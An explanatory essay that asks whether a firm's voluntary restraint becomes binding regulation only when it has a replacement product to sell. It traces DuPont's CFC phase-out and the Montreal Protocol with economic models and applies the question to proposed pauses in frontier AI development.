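# Replacement products and the path from corporate self-restraint to binding regulation

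## What does it mean to say that restraint needs a replacement product?

Companies sometimes give up a profitable product or practice before any law requires it, and governments sometimes later impose the same limit on the whole industry. A common explanation is that the firm that went first had something else to sell. The standard example is DuPont, a chemical company that gave up one family of refrigerants and sold others in its place. People who argue about whether AI companies should pause their work now cite DuPont too, some as a model and others as a warning against false hope.

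Restraint here means a firm's decision to stop, limit or delay something that earns it money or competitive position, before any law requires it to. A binding rule is an enforceable statute, regulation or treaty obligation that applies to every firm in the industry. A replacement product is something the same firm can sell in place of what it gives up.

The refrigerants were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were nontoxic, cheap to make, and useful in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, insulating foam and the cleaning of electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone, the gas that shields life from ultraviolet light. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, a single atom could destroy a great many ozone molecules. In 1985 British scientists reported a "hole" over Antarctica,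 where roughly half the ozone was disappearing each spring. Two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which required members to halve CFC production by 2000, and in 1990 they tightened it to a complete phase-out. The treaty restricted trade with non-members, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) counts 197 ratifying states, none of which has left. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) credits the treaty with ending 99% of world production of the chemicals it covers.

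In the mid-1970s, DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). It resisted regulation for a decade, then supported an international limit the year before the treaty. It expected to earn more from CFC substitutes than it had from CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe call this reversal the critical moment of the controversy.

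### The strong claim and the weak claim

In its strong form, the claim is that no binding rule follows a firm's self-restraint unless the firm has a replacement product. One sound counterexample is enough to refute this. It would need a firm that gave something up before the law required it and had nothing to sell instead, followed by a law or treaty that extended the same limit to its rivals. A case in which a firm had an excellent replacement and no law followed would not refute the claim, because it would show only that a replacement is not sufficient.

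In its weak form, the claim is only that a replacement makes a rule likelier. The difference is easy to see in terms of probability:

- Strong: P(rule | restraint, no replacement) = 0.
- Weak: P(rule | restraint, replacement) > P(rule | restraint, no replacement).

No single case can refute the weak claim. Refuting it would require comparing many firms and finding that limits became law about as often when the firm had no replacement to sell. That comparison is hard to make fairly because restraints that ended in a treaty are much better documented than products that firms quietly dropped with no law following. Having a replacement may also be what persuades a firm to hold back in the first place, in which case firms without one will seldom appear in the sample.

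Writers on the ozone treaty often come close to the strong claim. *The Success and Failure of the Montreal Protocol*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the big producers changed their position only after substitutes were discovered. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary to the outcome. But their conclusion covers only one treaty, and the CFC industry was unusual in several ways, including having fewer than half a dozen major producers. Because the industry had both few producers and available substitutes, this case alone cannot show which of the two mattered.

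### Four meanings of "having a substitute"

Some of the disagreement is about what "replacement" means. Suppose a bakery stops selling its walnut loaf because of allergies. Four things might make that bearable.

**The firm owns a replacement.** The bakery has its own recipe for a loaf without nuts. DuPont was in roughly this position. Dialogue Earth reports that the company identified the refrigerant HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. A firm can also have something less definite than a patent, such as expertise. Adil Najam, quoted in GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, says the market leaders knew their expertise would let them switch to substitutes faster than their newer competitors in Mexico, India, China and South Africa.

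**The replacement is ready.** "Ready" means on sale, or possible to make at commercial scale, at the time of the restraint. A compound that chemists have merely identified does not qualify. In *The Crisis That United Humanity*, a 2025 episode of the podcast *Your Undivided Attention* about ozone and AI, Susan Solomon calls it an "urban myth" that the CFC makers had alternatives ready to go. Solomon went to Antarctica in the 1980s to find out what was causing the ozone hole. Maxwell and Briscoe support her account, reporting that the candidates DuPont's scientists had found by the late 1970s were all too toxic or too expensive.

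**Customers have a user-side alternative.** The bakery's customers can buy nut-free bread at the supermarket. Solomon recalls Americans switching from spray deodorants to sticks in the 1970s, which required nothing of DuPont. Such an alternative makes a ban less burdensome for the public, but it may earn the restraining firm nothing or even lose it money. When electronics manufacturers learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions, or to skip the cleaning, they undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

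Doubt about whether users have an alternative can also delay a rule. American farmers insisted that they could not do without methyl bromide, a soil fumigant that damages ozone, and their lobbying won an exemption wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption". That delayed the phase-out by years. *The Success and Failure of the Montreal Protocol* adds that the chemical proved fairly easy to replace.

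**The firm has other revenue.** The bakery makes most of its money on coffee. According to the same essay, CFCs were "just one chemical among many" for their makers, whereas an oil company without fossil fuels would have almost nothing left. Solomon says CFCs were not profitable enough for the companies to fight very hard to keep them.

Whether the strong claim holds depends on which of these four readings is used. If the replacement has to be ready, DuPont, the best-known case for the claim, looks like a counterexample. If owning a promising candidate is enough, DuPont fits. If other revenue counts, the claim becomes almost impossible to refute, because a firm that gives up its only source of income does not usually survive to be studied. A user-side alternative is a fact about the market, and may exist even if the restraining firm has nothing to offer. The version worth testing is about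 a product that the firm itself can sell, with the product's readiness recorded separately. Otherwise a defender of the claim can answer every counterexample by switching to another meaning of "substitute".

### The ozone comparison in the AI debate

Advocates of a halt to advanced AI cited the ozone treaty early. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes national moratoria as the basis for an international treaty, cites the world's move from CFCs to "the safer HFC technology" as a precedent. That precedent included a safer technology to move to, which is the element now in dispute. The question has since become more pressing. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on a single day at the start of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that train the most capable models, all called for strict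 limits on their own field.

Most of the argument appears in a short exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum. In September 2024, on the anniversary of the Montreal Protocol, Tom Dlal called the treaty one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. A commenter objected that ozone was "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" because the industry was concentrated, there were very few plants, and the technology was very easy to replace. The commenter therefore considered it a poor guide to climate or AI. A reply argued that AI is a concentrated industry too, since only a handful of labs, all in one country, had frontier models, and that pausing them for a while "wouldn't actually be that hard".

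Solomon says the CFC makers had no finished alternative, but the existence of other options "made it something they could think about". She does not expect AI companies to think that way, because of how much money they believe they can make, and concludes that the public will have to push harder. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists "identifiable alternative technologies" among the conditions that let the Montreal Protocol work, and adds that AI has more diverse actors and more immediate competitive stakes than the environmental problems it discusses.

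Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who favours a treaty to halt AI development, concedes that far more money is at stake in AI than was in CFCs. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) puts the CFC market at around $10 billion and compares it with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. The second figure is four hundred times the first, but the two aren't directly comparable, because one is the size of a market and the other is what investors will pay for a company's whole future. Scher's own rough guess is a gap of one and a half orders of magnitude, or about thirtyfold, which is still large.

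Those who think the comparison still holds tend to argue that a few companies dominate the industry, often pointing to the chip makers that supply AI developers. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* names one company that makes the most advanced lithography machines (ASML), one that manufactures the most advanced chips (TSMC) and one that designs the most advanced AI processors (Nvidia). Scher estimates that about three factories make all the main processor components. Alex Baxter treats this supply chain as AI's equivalent of the ozone-depleting chemicals and proposes a treaty to cap the size of training runs.

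Having few producers and factories makes a rule easier to negotiate and police, but it doesn't give a developer anything to sell while it holds back, or a reason to want the rule. The chip makers also aren't the firms whose restraint is in question, and a cap on training would reduce their sales too.

PauseAI also argues that a pause would leave alone the products "that people already enjoy and use regularly", so users would need no alternative. By contrast, Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* likens AI to a material so embedded in daily life that it can't be removed without damage. The two views are compatible because PauseAI is referring to future models, while the plastics comparison concerns AI already in use.

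### The stages of a pause

"Pause" can refer to a halt at any of four stages of a frontier developer's work, and each costs the developer something different.

When a developer halts training, it stops work on its next model but can keep selling its current ones. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reported a two-week halt to training at OpenAI in 2026, along with new security controls. Scher's draft treaty would do something similar on a larger scale, banning big training runs but letting existing models keep running as long as none is already dangerous. A developer that halts training loses the income its next model would have brought and falls behind any rival that keeps training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among AI leaders that no lab could risk slowing down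 alone. Pacing, the term developers have lately preferred, is milder because training continues while capabilities grow more slowly.

In a halt to internal use, a company has a finished model but does not use it for its own research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Such a wait need not take anything away from customers, but it delays the company's research, which matters a great deal if rivals do not wait as well.

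At the release stage, the developer withholds a finished model from the public. It has already paid to train the model and earns nothing from it, while its older models keep selling until a competitor releases something better. Amodei also suggested that government should be able to block releases, or training itself.

Only a halt to sales, the withdrawal of a model that customers already pay for, directly cuts a developer's current income and forces existing users to find an alternative. If a rival offers a comparable model, those users can switch immediately, so the halt sends them to the rival.

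## How can a replacement product turn one firm's restraint into a rule for all?

A rule that binds every firm keeps customers from moving to a rival, and a replacement product can make such a rule more likely in four ways.

First, a replacement lowers the cost of restraint. A bakery that drops its walnut loaf loses less if the same customers buy its seed loaf. But the replacement has to sell while the old product is still on the market, and often it doesn't, because the old product became popular by being cheap.

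A firm can benefit from a binding rule even if its replacement product is too expensive to compete with the original. Few customers will pay more while another seller still offers the original. Once a law bans the original for all sellers, customers who need such a product have to buy the replacement. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the new refrigerants were projected to cost five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, and that only government intervention could create a market at such prices.

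A replacement also gives regulators evidence that compliance is feasible. Governments rarely know what it would cost an industry to give up a product, and the industry has a reason to exaggerate. Winter (2006), writing about European product regulation, argues that authorities often hold back from restrictions because they overestimate the costs and underestimate what firms could earn from substitutes. (He adds that they also sometimes overestimate a risk and ban an essential use.) If one company has already switched, its competitors can hardly claim that switching is impossible. Even a credible promise to stop making the old product may be enough evidence. When DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency called this an "unmistakable signal" that substitutes could be available soon.

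Finally, a replacement weakens opposition from customers, who fight a ban when they expect to pay for it. The replacement's price matters less to them if the old product was a small part of the cost of what they were buying. If a $500 refrigerator contains $2 of refrigerant, a replacement at ten times the price adds $18, or less than 4%. CFCs were in fact a small part of the cost of a new refrigerator or air conditioner, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. Users worried more about the machines they already owned. DuPont's announcement alarmed some of its biggest customers, who had billions of dollars of equipment that ran on CFCs and needed servicing.

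A replacement product reduces a firm's losses from holding back, or lets it profit from the rule, only if the firm owns the product. A user-side alternative from another company can still reassure regulators and customers, but that company then stands to gain from the rule. A firm with no replacement to sell could see its own limit become law because the other company lobbied for it.

### When a firm gains from a rule

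Three amounts determine whether a firm gains from a rule:

- N is what it earns when nobody faces a limit.
- A is what it earns if it stops alone while its rivals carry on.
- R is what it earns if it stops and a rule makes its rivals stop too.

On profit alone, the firm backs the rule if R > N. The difference, R − N, is its stake in the rule.

In an invented example, the old product earns the firm 10 a year. The replacement earns 0 while rivals still sell the old product, and 15 once a rule takes the old product off the market.

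| | No limit on anyone (N) | Firm stops alone (A) | Firm stops and a rule binds its rivals (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a replacement | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Same firm, no replacement | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With the replacement, the firm's stake is 5 a year. Restraint alone still costs it the full 10, as it would without a replacement. The firm therefore has good reason to lobby for a rule, but no reason to go first unless doing so helps bring the rule about.

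Suppose it does help. Let p be the chance that a year of lone restraint leads to a rule that would not otherwise have come, and T the number of years the firm expects to benefit from that rule. If the firm can go back to the old product when no rule arrives, and if we ignore interest, going first pays when

p × T × (R − N) > N − A.

With these numbers, the rule has to last more than two years if it is certain to follow, and more than four if the odds are even. A replacement that earned 6 while the old product was still on sale would cut the cost of going first from 10 to 4, and a rule that was certain to follow would then have to last only about ten months.

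If the firm can't go back, for instance because it has dismantled its plant, it risks earning nothing in every later year. Even odds of a rule are then not enough, however long the rule would last, and the chance has to be better than two in three.

Without a replacement, the firm's stake is −10, so it would rather have no limit. But if it has already stopped for good, a rule costs it nothing more, because it earns 0 either way. Such a firm has no financial reason to campaign for or against the rule, though its managers might still want it because they think the product is dangerous.

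This analysis covers only whether the firm supports a rule. A legislature can pass one even if every affected company objects, so a firm's negative stake makes a rule harder to pass but not impossible.

### Restraint as a signal to regulators

*A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) models how a firm's early switch to a clean technology could persuade a government to require it. Two firms make the same good and can use either a dirty technology or a clean one. The clean one costs the leading firm an extra θ per unit and its rival an extra θ + c, so c is the leader's cost advantage. Both firms know whether θ is low or high, but the government doesn't, although it knows how much damage the dirty technology causes. The government observes what the leader does in the first period and then decides whether to require the clean technology in the second.

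Denicolò makes three assumptions:

- The leader earns more when both firms must use the clean technology than when both use the dirty one, whether θ is low or high. This is the condition R > N.
- The rule benefits society if θ is low and harms it if θ is high.
- The government starts out too pessimistic about θ to regulate without new evidence.

Under the first assumption, the leader gains from the rule whether the clean technology is cheap or expensive, so it would call the technology cheap either way. Its word alone is therefore not credible. To be believed, it has to switch early, at a cost to itself.

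Whether an early switch leads to a rule depends on how much the leader values the period after the rule compared with the period before it. If it values the later period too little, it never switches early and no rule follows. In a middle range, only a low-cost leader finds switching worthwhile, so the switch proves that its costs are low and the government regulates. If the later period matters a great deal, a high-cost leader will sometimes switch too, to pass as low-cost. The government then cannot be sure whether the leader's costs are low, and may impose a rule that does more harm than good.

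In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, the highest price any customer would pay is 1, a high θ is 1/8 and the leader's advantage is 1/4. His formulas give a high-cost leader a profit of about 0.111 when both firms are dirty, 0.063 when it alone is clean, and 0.141 when both must be clean. By switching early, it gives up 0.049 now to gain 0.030 later, so bluffing is profitable only if the later period counts more than about 1.65 times as much as the earlier one.

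In this version of the model, the leader gains from the rule only if c > θ, meaning that its advantage over its rival must exceed the extra cost it bears itself. A firm with no advantage gains nothing and never switches early. The rival is always in that position, and Denicolò notes that it also has no credible way to make its case to the government. A company with no replacement resembles the rival. In the model, it doesn't hold back, so it sends no signal and its actions lead to no rule.

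Denicolò's model gives some support to the strong claim, but it leaves out two important things. Its firms care only about profit, so none holds back for fear of what its product might do. Its government is uncertain only about costs, whereas real governments are often unsure about the danger, and a firm that gives up revenue without a replacement product may be providing evidence about the danger. Denicolò describes the conditions for his result as restrictive and offers it as a complement to other explanations of why firms do more than the law requires.

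The main alternative is pre-emption, in which firms clean up to avoid a law or to get a milder one. American emissions of seventeen toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, when no law yet restricted them, and one explanation is that companies expected regulation. A firm trying to pre-empt a law would prefer no law at all, whereas a firm sending Denicolò's signal wants the law and may lobby for it. Restraint looks the same from outside in both cases, so lobbying is better evidence of what the firm wants.

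*For Safety or Profit?* (2019) finds that firms can also get stricter standards on their own products by choosing which scientific information to give regulators. It combines a study of American health and safety standards with a formal model of when firms seek such standards.

Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, uses a model without hidden information. A regulator announces a standard, firms decide how much to invest in making compliance cheaper, and the regulator then revises the standard based on what they achieved. Innovation encourages the regulator to tighten the standard. This reduces the innovator's profits by raising its own costs, which Puller calls the ratchet effect, but increases them by raising its rivals' costs.

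In Puller's main example, a monopolist doesn't innovate because it has no rivals to burden. With two competing firms, both innovate, and the regulator requires a 97% cut in the harm done by each unit sold. If most of what one firm learns leaks to the other, neither innovates, because neither can gain an advantage over the other.

But the regulator in these examples still imposes a standard when nobody innovates, though a weaker one. It requires a 77% cut from the monopolist and a 90% cut from the two firms whose discoveries leak. This result depends on Puller's assumption that firms can always comply at some price, which is not true of a product that has no safe version.

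When only one company can make a replacement, the advantage that makes it want a rule can, if it is large enough, make the government reluctant to pass one. In Puller's simulation, as the rival's compliance costs rise, the regulator first eases the standard to keep the market competitive. At higher costs it sets a strict standard even though the rival has to leave the market, and at very high costs it doesn't regulate at all. Puller notes that in 1998 the US Department of Energy feared that requiring refrigerators to be as efficient as the leading firm's would raise antitrust concerns.

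The form of the rule also matters. A government that taxes pollution instead of limiting it lowers the tax when clean technology gets cheaper, which helps the innovator's rivals. A firm that wants to raise its rivals' costs therefore has a reason not to innovate.

### Laws that ask about alternatives

Some laws require officials to consider alternatives before they restrict a product or grant an exemption. Under the Stockholm Convention, a treaty against toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, members evaluate possible controls on a chemical before deciding whether to add it to the treaty's lists. The evaluation should cover alternative products and processes, and the treaty's secretariat says to consider their technical feasibility, costs, efficacy, risk, availability and accessibility.

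This list is "indicative" under the treaty, and members can restrict a chemical that doesn't satisfy every item. Where alternatives are lacking, members can restrict the chemical but exempt particular uses, as they did with PFOS, a long-lasting chemical found in some firefighting foams. In a later decision, published by the UK Government (2024), they considered a report on alternatives and advice on whether the exemptions were still needed.

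The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, is stricter. Once the EU puts a substance "of very high concern" on its authorisation list, companies need permission to keep using it after a set date. A company can get permission by showing that it controls the risk adequately, but this isn't possible for some of the most worrying substances, including those for which no safe level can be determined. Otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020), a company can get permission only if the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and there is no suitable alternative.

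Much of the argument has been about which alternatives count as suitable, and for whom. A court judgment on lead chromate pigments added the question of whether an alternative is available "in general", not just to the applicant. The Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, advises that a company might still get permission if alternatives exist in the EU but aren't feasible for that company. The campaign groups ChemSec and ClientEarth complain that the EU has granted permission even where suitable alternatives existed, which "rewards the laggards and frustrates the frontrunners". A company that has invested in a safer substance loses sales when a competitor gets permission to keep using the old one.

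Neither law requires a replacement to exist before a binding rule is made. Under REACH the restriction comes first, and the lack of an alternative is one of the grounds for an exception. Even then, the applicant has to show that the benefits outweigh the risk. Both laws also concern the alternatives available to users, so it makes no legal difference whether the first firm to hold back has its own replacement.

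### Stakes that need no replacement

A firm can satisfy R > N without having anything new to sell. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described one way in 1975, and *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* (Keohane, Revesz and Stavins, 1997) explains it in simple terms. A rule that forces every firm to produce less makes the product scarce and raises its price. If the price rises above the average cost of production, firms that were only breaking even start to make money.

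Suppose ten bakeries each sell 100 loaves a day at $2, which is what a loaf costs them to make. A rule limits each bakery to 80. With 200 fewer loaves on sale, the price rises to $2.60. The cost per loaf also rises, to $2.10, because the ovens stand idle for part of the day. Each bakery now earns a profit of 50 cents a loaf, or $40 a day, where it used to earn none.

If only one bakery cut back to 80 loaves, it would remove just 20 from the market. If the price moved in proportion, it would rise to $2.06, and that bakery would lose 4 cents on every loaf while its nine rivals each made 6 cents a loaf. So no bakery would adopt the limit alone, even though every bakery would gain if it applied to all of them.

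These profits attract newcomers, so they last only if something keeps newcomers out. Keohane and colleagues suggest this as a reason established firms favour rules that are tougher on new plants than on old ones. Denicolò gives a similar example in which the leading firm has no cost advantage. It wants the clean technology made compulsory because the extra cost would deter a competitor from entering the market. The firm needs a way to comply, but it doesn't have to be better than its competitors' way.

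A government can also take the gains back. When limits on CFCs made the remaining supply scarce, Congress taxed the windfall.

Evidence that firms act on such stakes was thin when Keohane and colleagues reviewed it. One study found that the share prices of cotton producers rose when the US government announced limits on cotton dust, as the theory predicts. A more comprehensive study reached the opposite conclusion. A third found that legislators with a paper producer in their district voted against water pollution controls whether or not that producer stood to gain an advantage over its competitors.

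A rule can also end costly rivalry. Suppose two firms would each earn 10 a year without advertising, but each spends 4 on advertising that only cancels out the other's, leaving both with 6. A firm that stops alone loses customers and earns 3, but if a law stops both, each earns 10. Each firm therefore gains 4 from the law without needing a new product. A well-known possible example is cigarette makers' acceptance of a ban on broadcast advertising in the United States. Earlier, US railroads supported a federal law against price discrimination because selective discounts were undermining their cartels, though other groups also wanted the law.

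Rivalry over a shared resource can have the same effect. Kotchen and Salant (2009), in *A Free Lunch in the Commons*, show when raising costs can increase the profits of everyone using such a resource. In a crowded fishing ground, for example, each boat's catch makes the remaining fish harder to find. A restriction that makes fishing more expensive also leads boats to fish less, and if the stock recovers enough, every boat can make a higher profit.

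This kind of stake depends on the firms mostly competing for the same customers. If advertising brought in new smokers as well as moving existing ones between brands, a ban would also reduce the industry's sales. The same question arises for AI developers who say that none of them can slow down alone. A common limit would save each of them the cost of keeping up with the others, but it would also delay products that might have brought in new customers.

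The last kind of stake is protection from other laws. Competitors who agree among themselves to hold back may be breaking competition law, and a statute that imposes the same limit removes that risk. A single national rule can also replace a patchwork of local ones. CFC makers faced the prospect of such a patchwork in the mid-1970s, when a dozen states were considering bills. A rule can also head off a stricter one. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont preferred the Montreal Protocol to the domestic regulation it expected otherwise, which would have required a faster phase-out.

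Legal relief changes what the firm compares the rule with. In the earlier example, one firm earned 10 and had no replacement. Suppose lawsuits and state bans are about to cut its earnings to 2. A national limit that ended the lawsuits and left it with 4 would now be worth supporting, even though the firm would still earn much less than before.

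## Did DuPont have a replacement to sell when it gave up CFCs?

DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. It already sold one chemical that could replace them in some uses, but it expected the most important replacements to take at least five more years. Its target for stopping was the end of the century, which left about twelve years to keep selling CFCs while it got the new chemicals ready.

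| Date | Event | What DuPont could sell in place of CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| June 1975 | DuPont promises to stop making CFCs if research shows harm | Nothing for spray cans |
| Early 1980s | DuPont ends its research on alternatives | HCFC-22 for some cooling; other candidates too toxic or too expensive |
| September 1986 | DuPont backs an international limit on CFCs | HCFC-22 for some cooling; the rest about five years away |
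| March 1988 | DuPont announces that it will phase out CFCs | HCFC-22; HFC-134a still in safety tests |
| June 1990 | Governments agree to end CFC production by 2000 | HCFC-22; commercial production of HFC-134a due by the end of the year |
| 1991 | DuPont launches its first HFC refrigerants | HCFCs and HFCs |

The economist Eugenie Dugoua explains the chemistry in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023). CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one of them with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does less harm to ozone. Replacing both gives an HFC, which contains no chlorine. Chemists had known about these molecules for decades. The hard part was making them cheaply in bulk, finding out whether they were toxic, and redesigning the machines that would use them.

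### The spray-can ban

A buyer of CFCs gave them up before any of the makers did. On 17 June 1975 Johnson Wax, a household products company now called SC Johnson, removed CFCs from all its aerosols. SC Johnson's *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols* reports that another chief executive yelled in a meeting that the decision would ruin the industry. In most places the company had replacement propellants ready, propane and isobutane, which are among the cheapest gases and eventually saved it millions of dollars. In several countries where it had no alternative yet, it left the aerosol business. It also stopped selling antiperspirants in Britain, where it was the market leader.

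DuPont made its own promise thirteen days later. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study of the company, quotes a newspaper advertisement of 30 June in which DuPont promised to stop making any CFC that "reputable evidence" showed to be a health hazard. The case study also reports that two weeks later a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman dismissing the ozone theory as "a science fiction tale". The promise cost DuPont no sales, and DuPont itself would judge the evidence. Meanwhile, it asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for more research, and warned that CFC-related businesses employed more than 200,000 Americans.

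Maxwell and Briscoe report that other big consumer brands followed Johnson Wax, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. According to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products* (1978), American emissions of CFCs from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, the year before any federal ban took effect. From October 1978, federal agencies barred companies from making CFCs for most spray products, exempting a few uses they considered essential, such as some asthma inhalers.

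The ban was easy on the public because the alternatives were cheaper. When the agencies proposed it in 1977, the Consumer Product Safety Commission said that sprays without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less. Johnson Wax therefore fits the claim that restraint becomes law when the firm has a replacement. DuPont, the largest producer, had shown no such restraint. It had hoped to sell a less damaging propellant, but the market and the regulators moved too fast, and a spokesman complained that the timetable left the company "without a short-term replacement for aerosol products". This did not stop the rule, because users could buy a replacement elsewhere.

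The ban also gave DuPont a lasting reason to dislike rules that applied only in the United States. European governments let their companies keep selling CFCs for aerosols, and Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that DuPont and other American makers lost 20% of the world market. With too many plants and too few buyers, they could not raise prices, and CFC prices stayed flat after inflation for more than a decade.

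### Why DuPont stopped looking for alternatives

DuPont spent about $70 million on research into alternatives in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. In 1980 the company published findings that several compounds were environmentally acceptable and had the right physical properties for some, but not all, uses of CFCs.

Price was a major obstacle to selling alternatives to CFCs. Dugoua reports that manufacturers expected them to cost two to five times as much. Richard Heckert, a DuPont executive who later became its chairman, wrote that the alternatives "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

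Only a law could have changed that, and a law was becoming less likely. In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend its controls beyond spray cans. DuPont helped organise a lobby of CFC makers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. The Alliance soon had little to do, because the new Reagan administration disliked regulation and public interest had faded after the aerosol ban. By 1983 the National Academy of Sciences had also cut its forecast of ozone loss from 16% to between 2% and 4%. DuPont stopped funding its research.

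In the early 1980s, DuPont had several possible replacements for CFCs and the skill to develop them, but it did not voluntarily limit its CFC business or ask for regulation. It resumed its research on replacements in 1986, when regulation again looked likely.

### Support for a limit, 1986 and 1987

By the mid-1980s, CFC sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the sales lost in American spray cans. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began to model the effects of further growth and found that it would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario. The company's internal assessment concluded that production should not rise above its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

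In September DuPont published a statement supporting an international agreement to limit CFC emissions, though it still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger. It said that it already made HCFC-22 in large quantities and that this could replace CFC-12 in more refrigerators and air conditioners if manufacturers redesigned the equipment. It said other compounds could be available in volume in roughly five years, given "the necessary incentives". That time would be needed to test for toxicity, build new plants and adapt customers' machines.

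European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough and was keeping it quiet. DuPont's public forecast still had a large effect. Maxwell and Briscoe write that the case for phasing out CFCs became much stronger once the industry had conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years. Negotiators could conclude that a limit was feasible without seeing a finished product, because DuPont, the company best placed to know, had given them a believable estimate of when one would arrive.

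The price forecasts also suggest how DuPont might profit. Andersen and colleagues describe a team of international experts that the EPA assembled in 1987, when CFCs sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. The team estimated that replacements would cost three to five times as much to produce, or roughly $4 to $9 a kilogram if the CFC price is the base. Maxwell and Briscoe's projected selling price, five to ten times that of CFCs, works out at $6.50 to $17.50. The two forecasts are separate and rough, but together they allow for a healthy profit margin.

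DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA and environmental groups pressed for ten. The 50% cut in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 was stricter than the freeze DuPont had favoured but much milder than the EPA's proposal.

At this stage DuPont had asked for a limit but had not offered to stop making anything itself. A treaty to halve CFC production therefore came before DuPont's restraint, which could have influenced only the stricter rules that followed.

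### The decision to stop, and the rules that followed

In February 1988 three American senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. Heckert, by then chairman, refused on 4 March, writing that the evidence did not yet point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March NASA's Ozone Trends Panel reported that the ozone layer over the northern hemisphere had already thinned by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland, the panel's only member from industry, and Steed recommended that DuPont cut production. In less than a week senior managers decided to end it entirely, and DuPont announced the decision on 24 March.

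The market at stake was worth $2.7 billion a year, and DuPont dominated it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont was relying heavily on HFC-134a to replace the two main refrigerants, but the compound still had to pass health and environmental tests, which the company expected to take at least five years. Steed said there were no guarantees, since a slight change to a molecule could make it far more toxic. DuPont had recently found that a promising replacement for a CFC used as an electronics solvent was highly toxic to laboratory animals.

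HCFC-22 was the exception. Home air conditioners already ran on it, and in 1988 the Food and Drug Administration approved it for making foam food packaging. But it could not directly replace CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners, which used most of the CFC refrigerants. In August 1988, The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported that no substitute yet matched CFCs for efficiency or durability.

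DuPont had only a partial replacement ready to sell when it gave up CFCs, but its long deadline made this manageable. *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, an article by Joseph Glas, the head of the division that made them, describes an "orderly transition" to a complete phase-out by the turn of the century. DuPont could keep earning money from CFCs until then, so it did not need a complete replacement until the end of the phase-out. Its main risks were that the new chemicals would fail their tests, or that customers who now knew CFCs were ending would switch to something else.

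According to Falkner, CFCs also made up only 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987, and their profit margins were below the company's average. A failed replacement would have hurt one division without threatening the company.

Falkner argues that DuPont's decision changed the negotiations more than any scientific or political event did. Until then, companies and many officials had thought a complete phase-out might be impossible. The order of events gives his argument some support. The head of the EPA first called for a complete phase-out in September 1988, six months after DuPont's decision, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation* (1988). In December Hoechst, Germany's largest CFC maker, which got only about 0.5% of its turnover from CFCs, also accepted an eventual phase-out. The following April Hoechst set a deadline of 1995, and the German government pressed the rest of the European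 Community to adopt the same date.

In March 1989 the European Community and the United States both backed a phase-out by 2000, though President George H. W. Bush added "provided that safe substitutes are available". Later that year the treaty's technology panel, which included experts from industry, concluded that countries could cut the five controlled CFCs by more than 95% by 2000. Governments made a full phase-out binding in London in June 1990. The Europeans had wanted to finish by 1997, but the United States and Japan insisted on 2000, and DuPont doubted that the earlier date was possible.

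DuPont was by then close to having its main replacement, HFC-134a. It had committed more than $30 million to research on alternatives in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, the largest such effort in the industry. In 1988 observers did not expect any company to make HFC-134a on a commercial scale before 1993, but a year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990. Carmakers had jointly promised to adopt HFC-134a as soon as they could get it, before anyone was producing it commercially. Andersen and colleagues credit that promise with giving chemical companies the confidence to invest early.

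DuPont introduced its first HFC refrigerants, sold under the name Suva, in 1991, according to the trade magazine ACHR News. Governments had therefore agreed to end CFC production before DuPont had an HFC on the market, but by then the company already had good reason to expect one.

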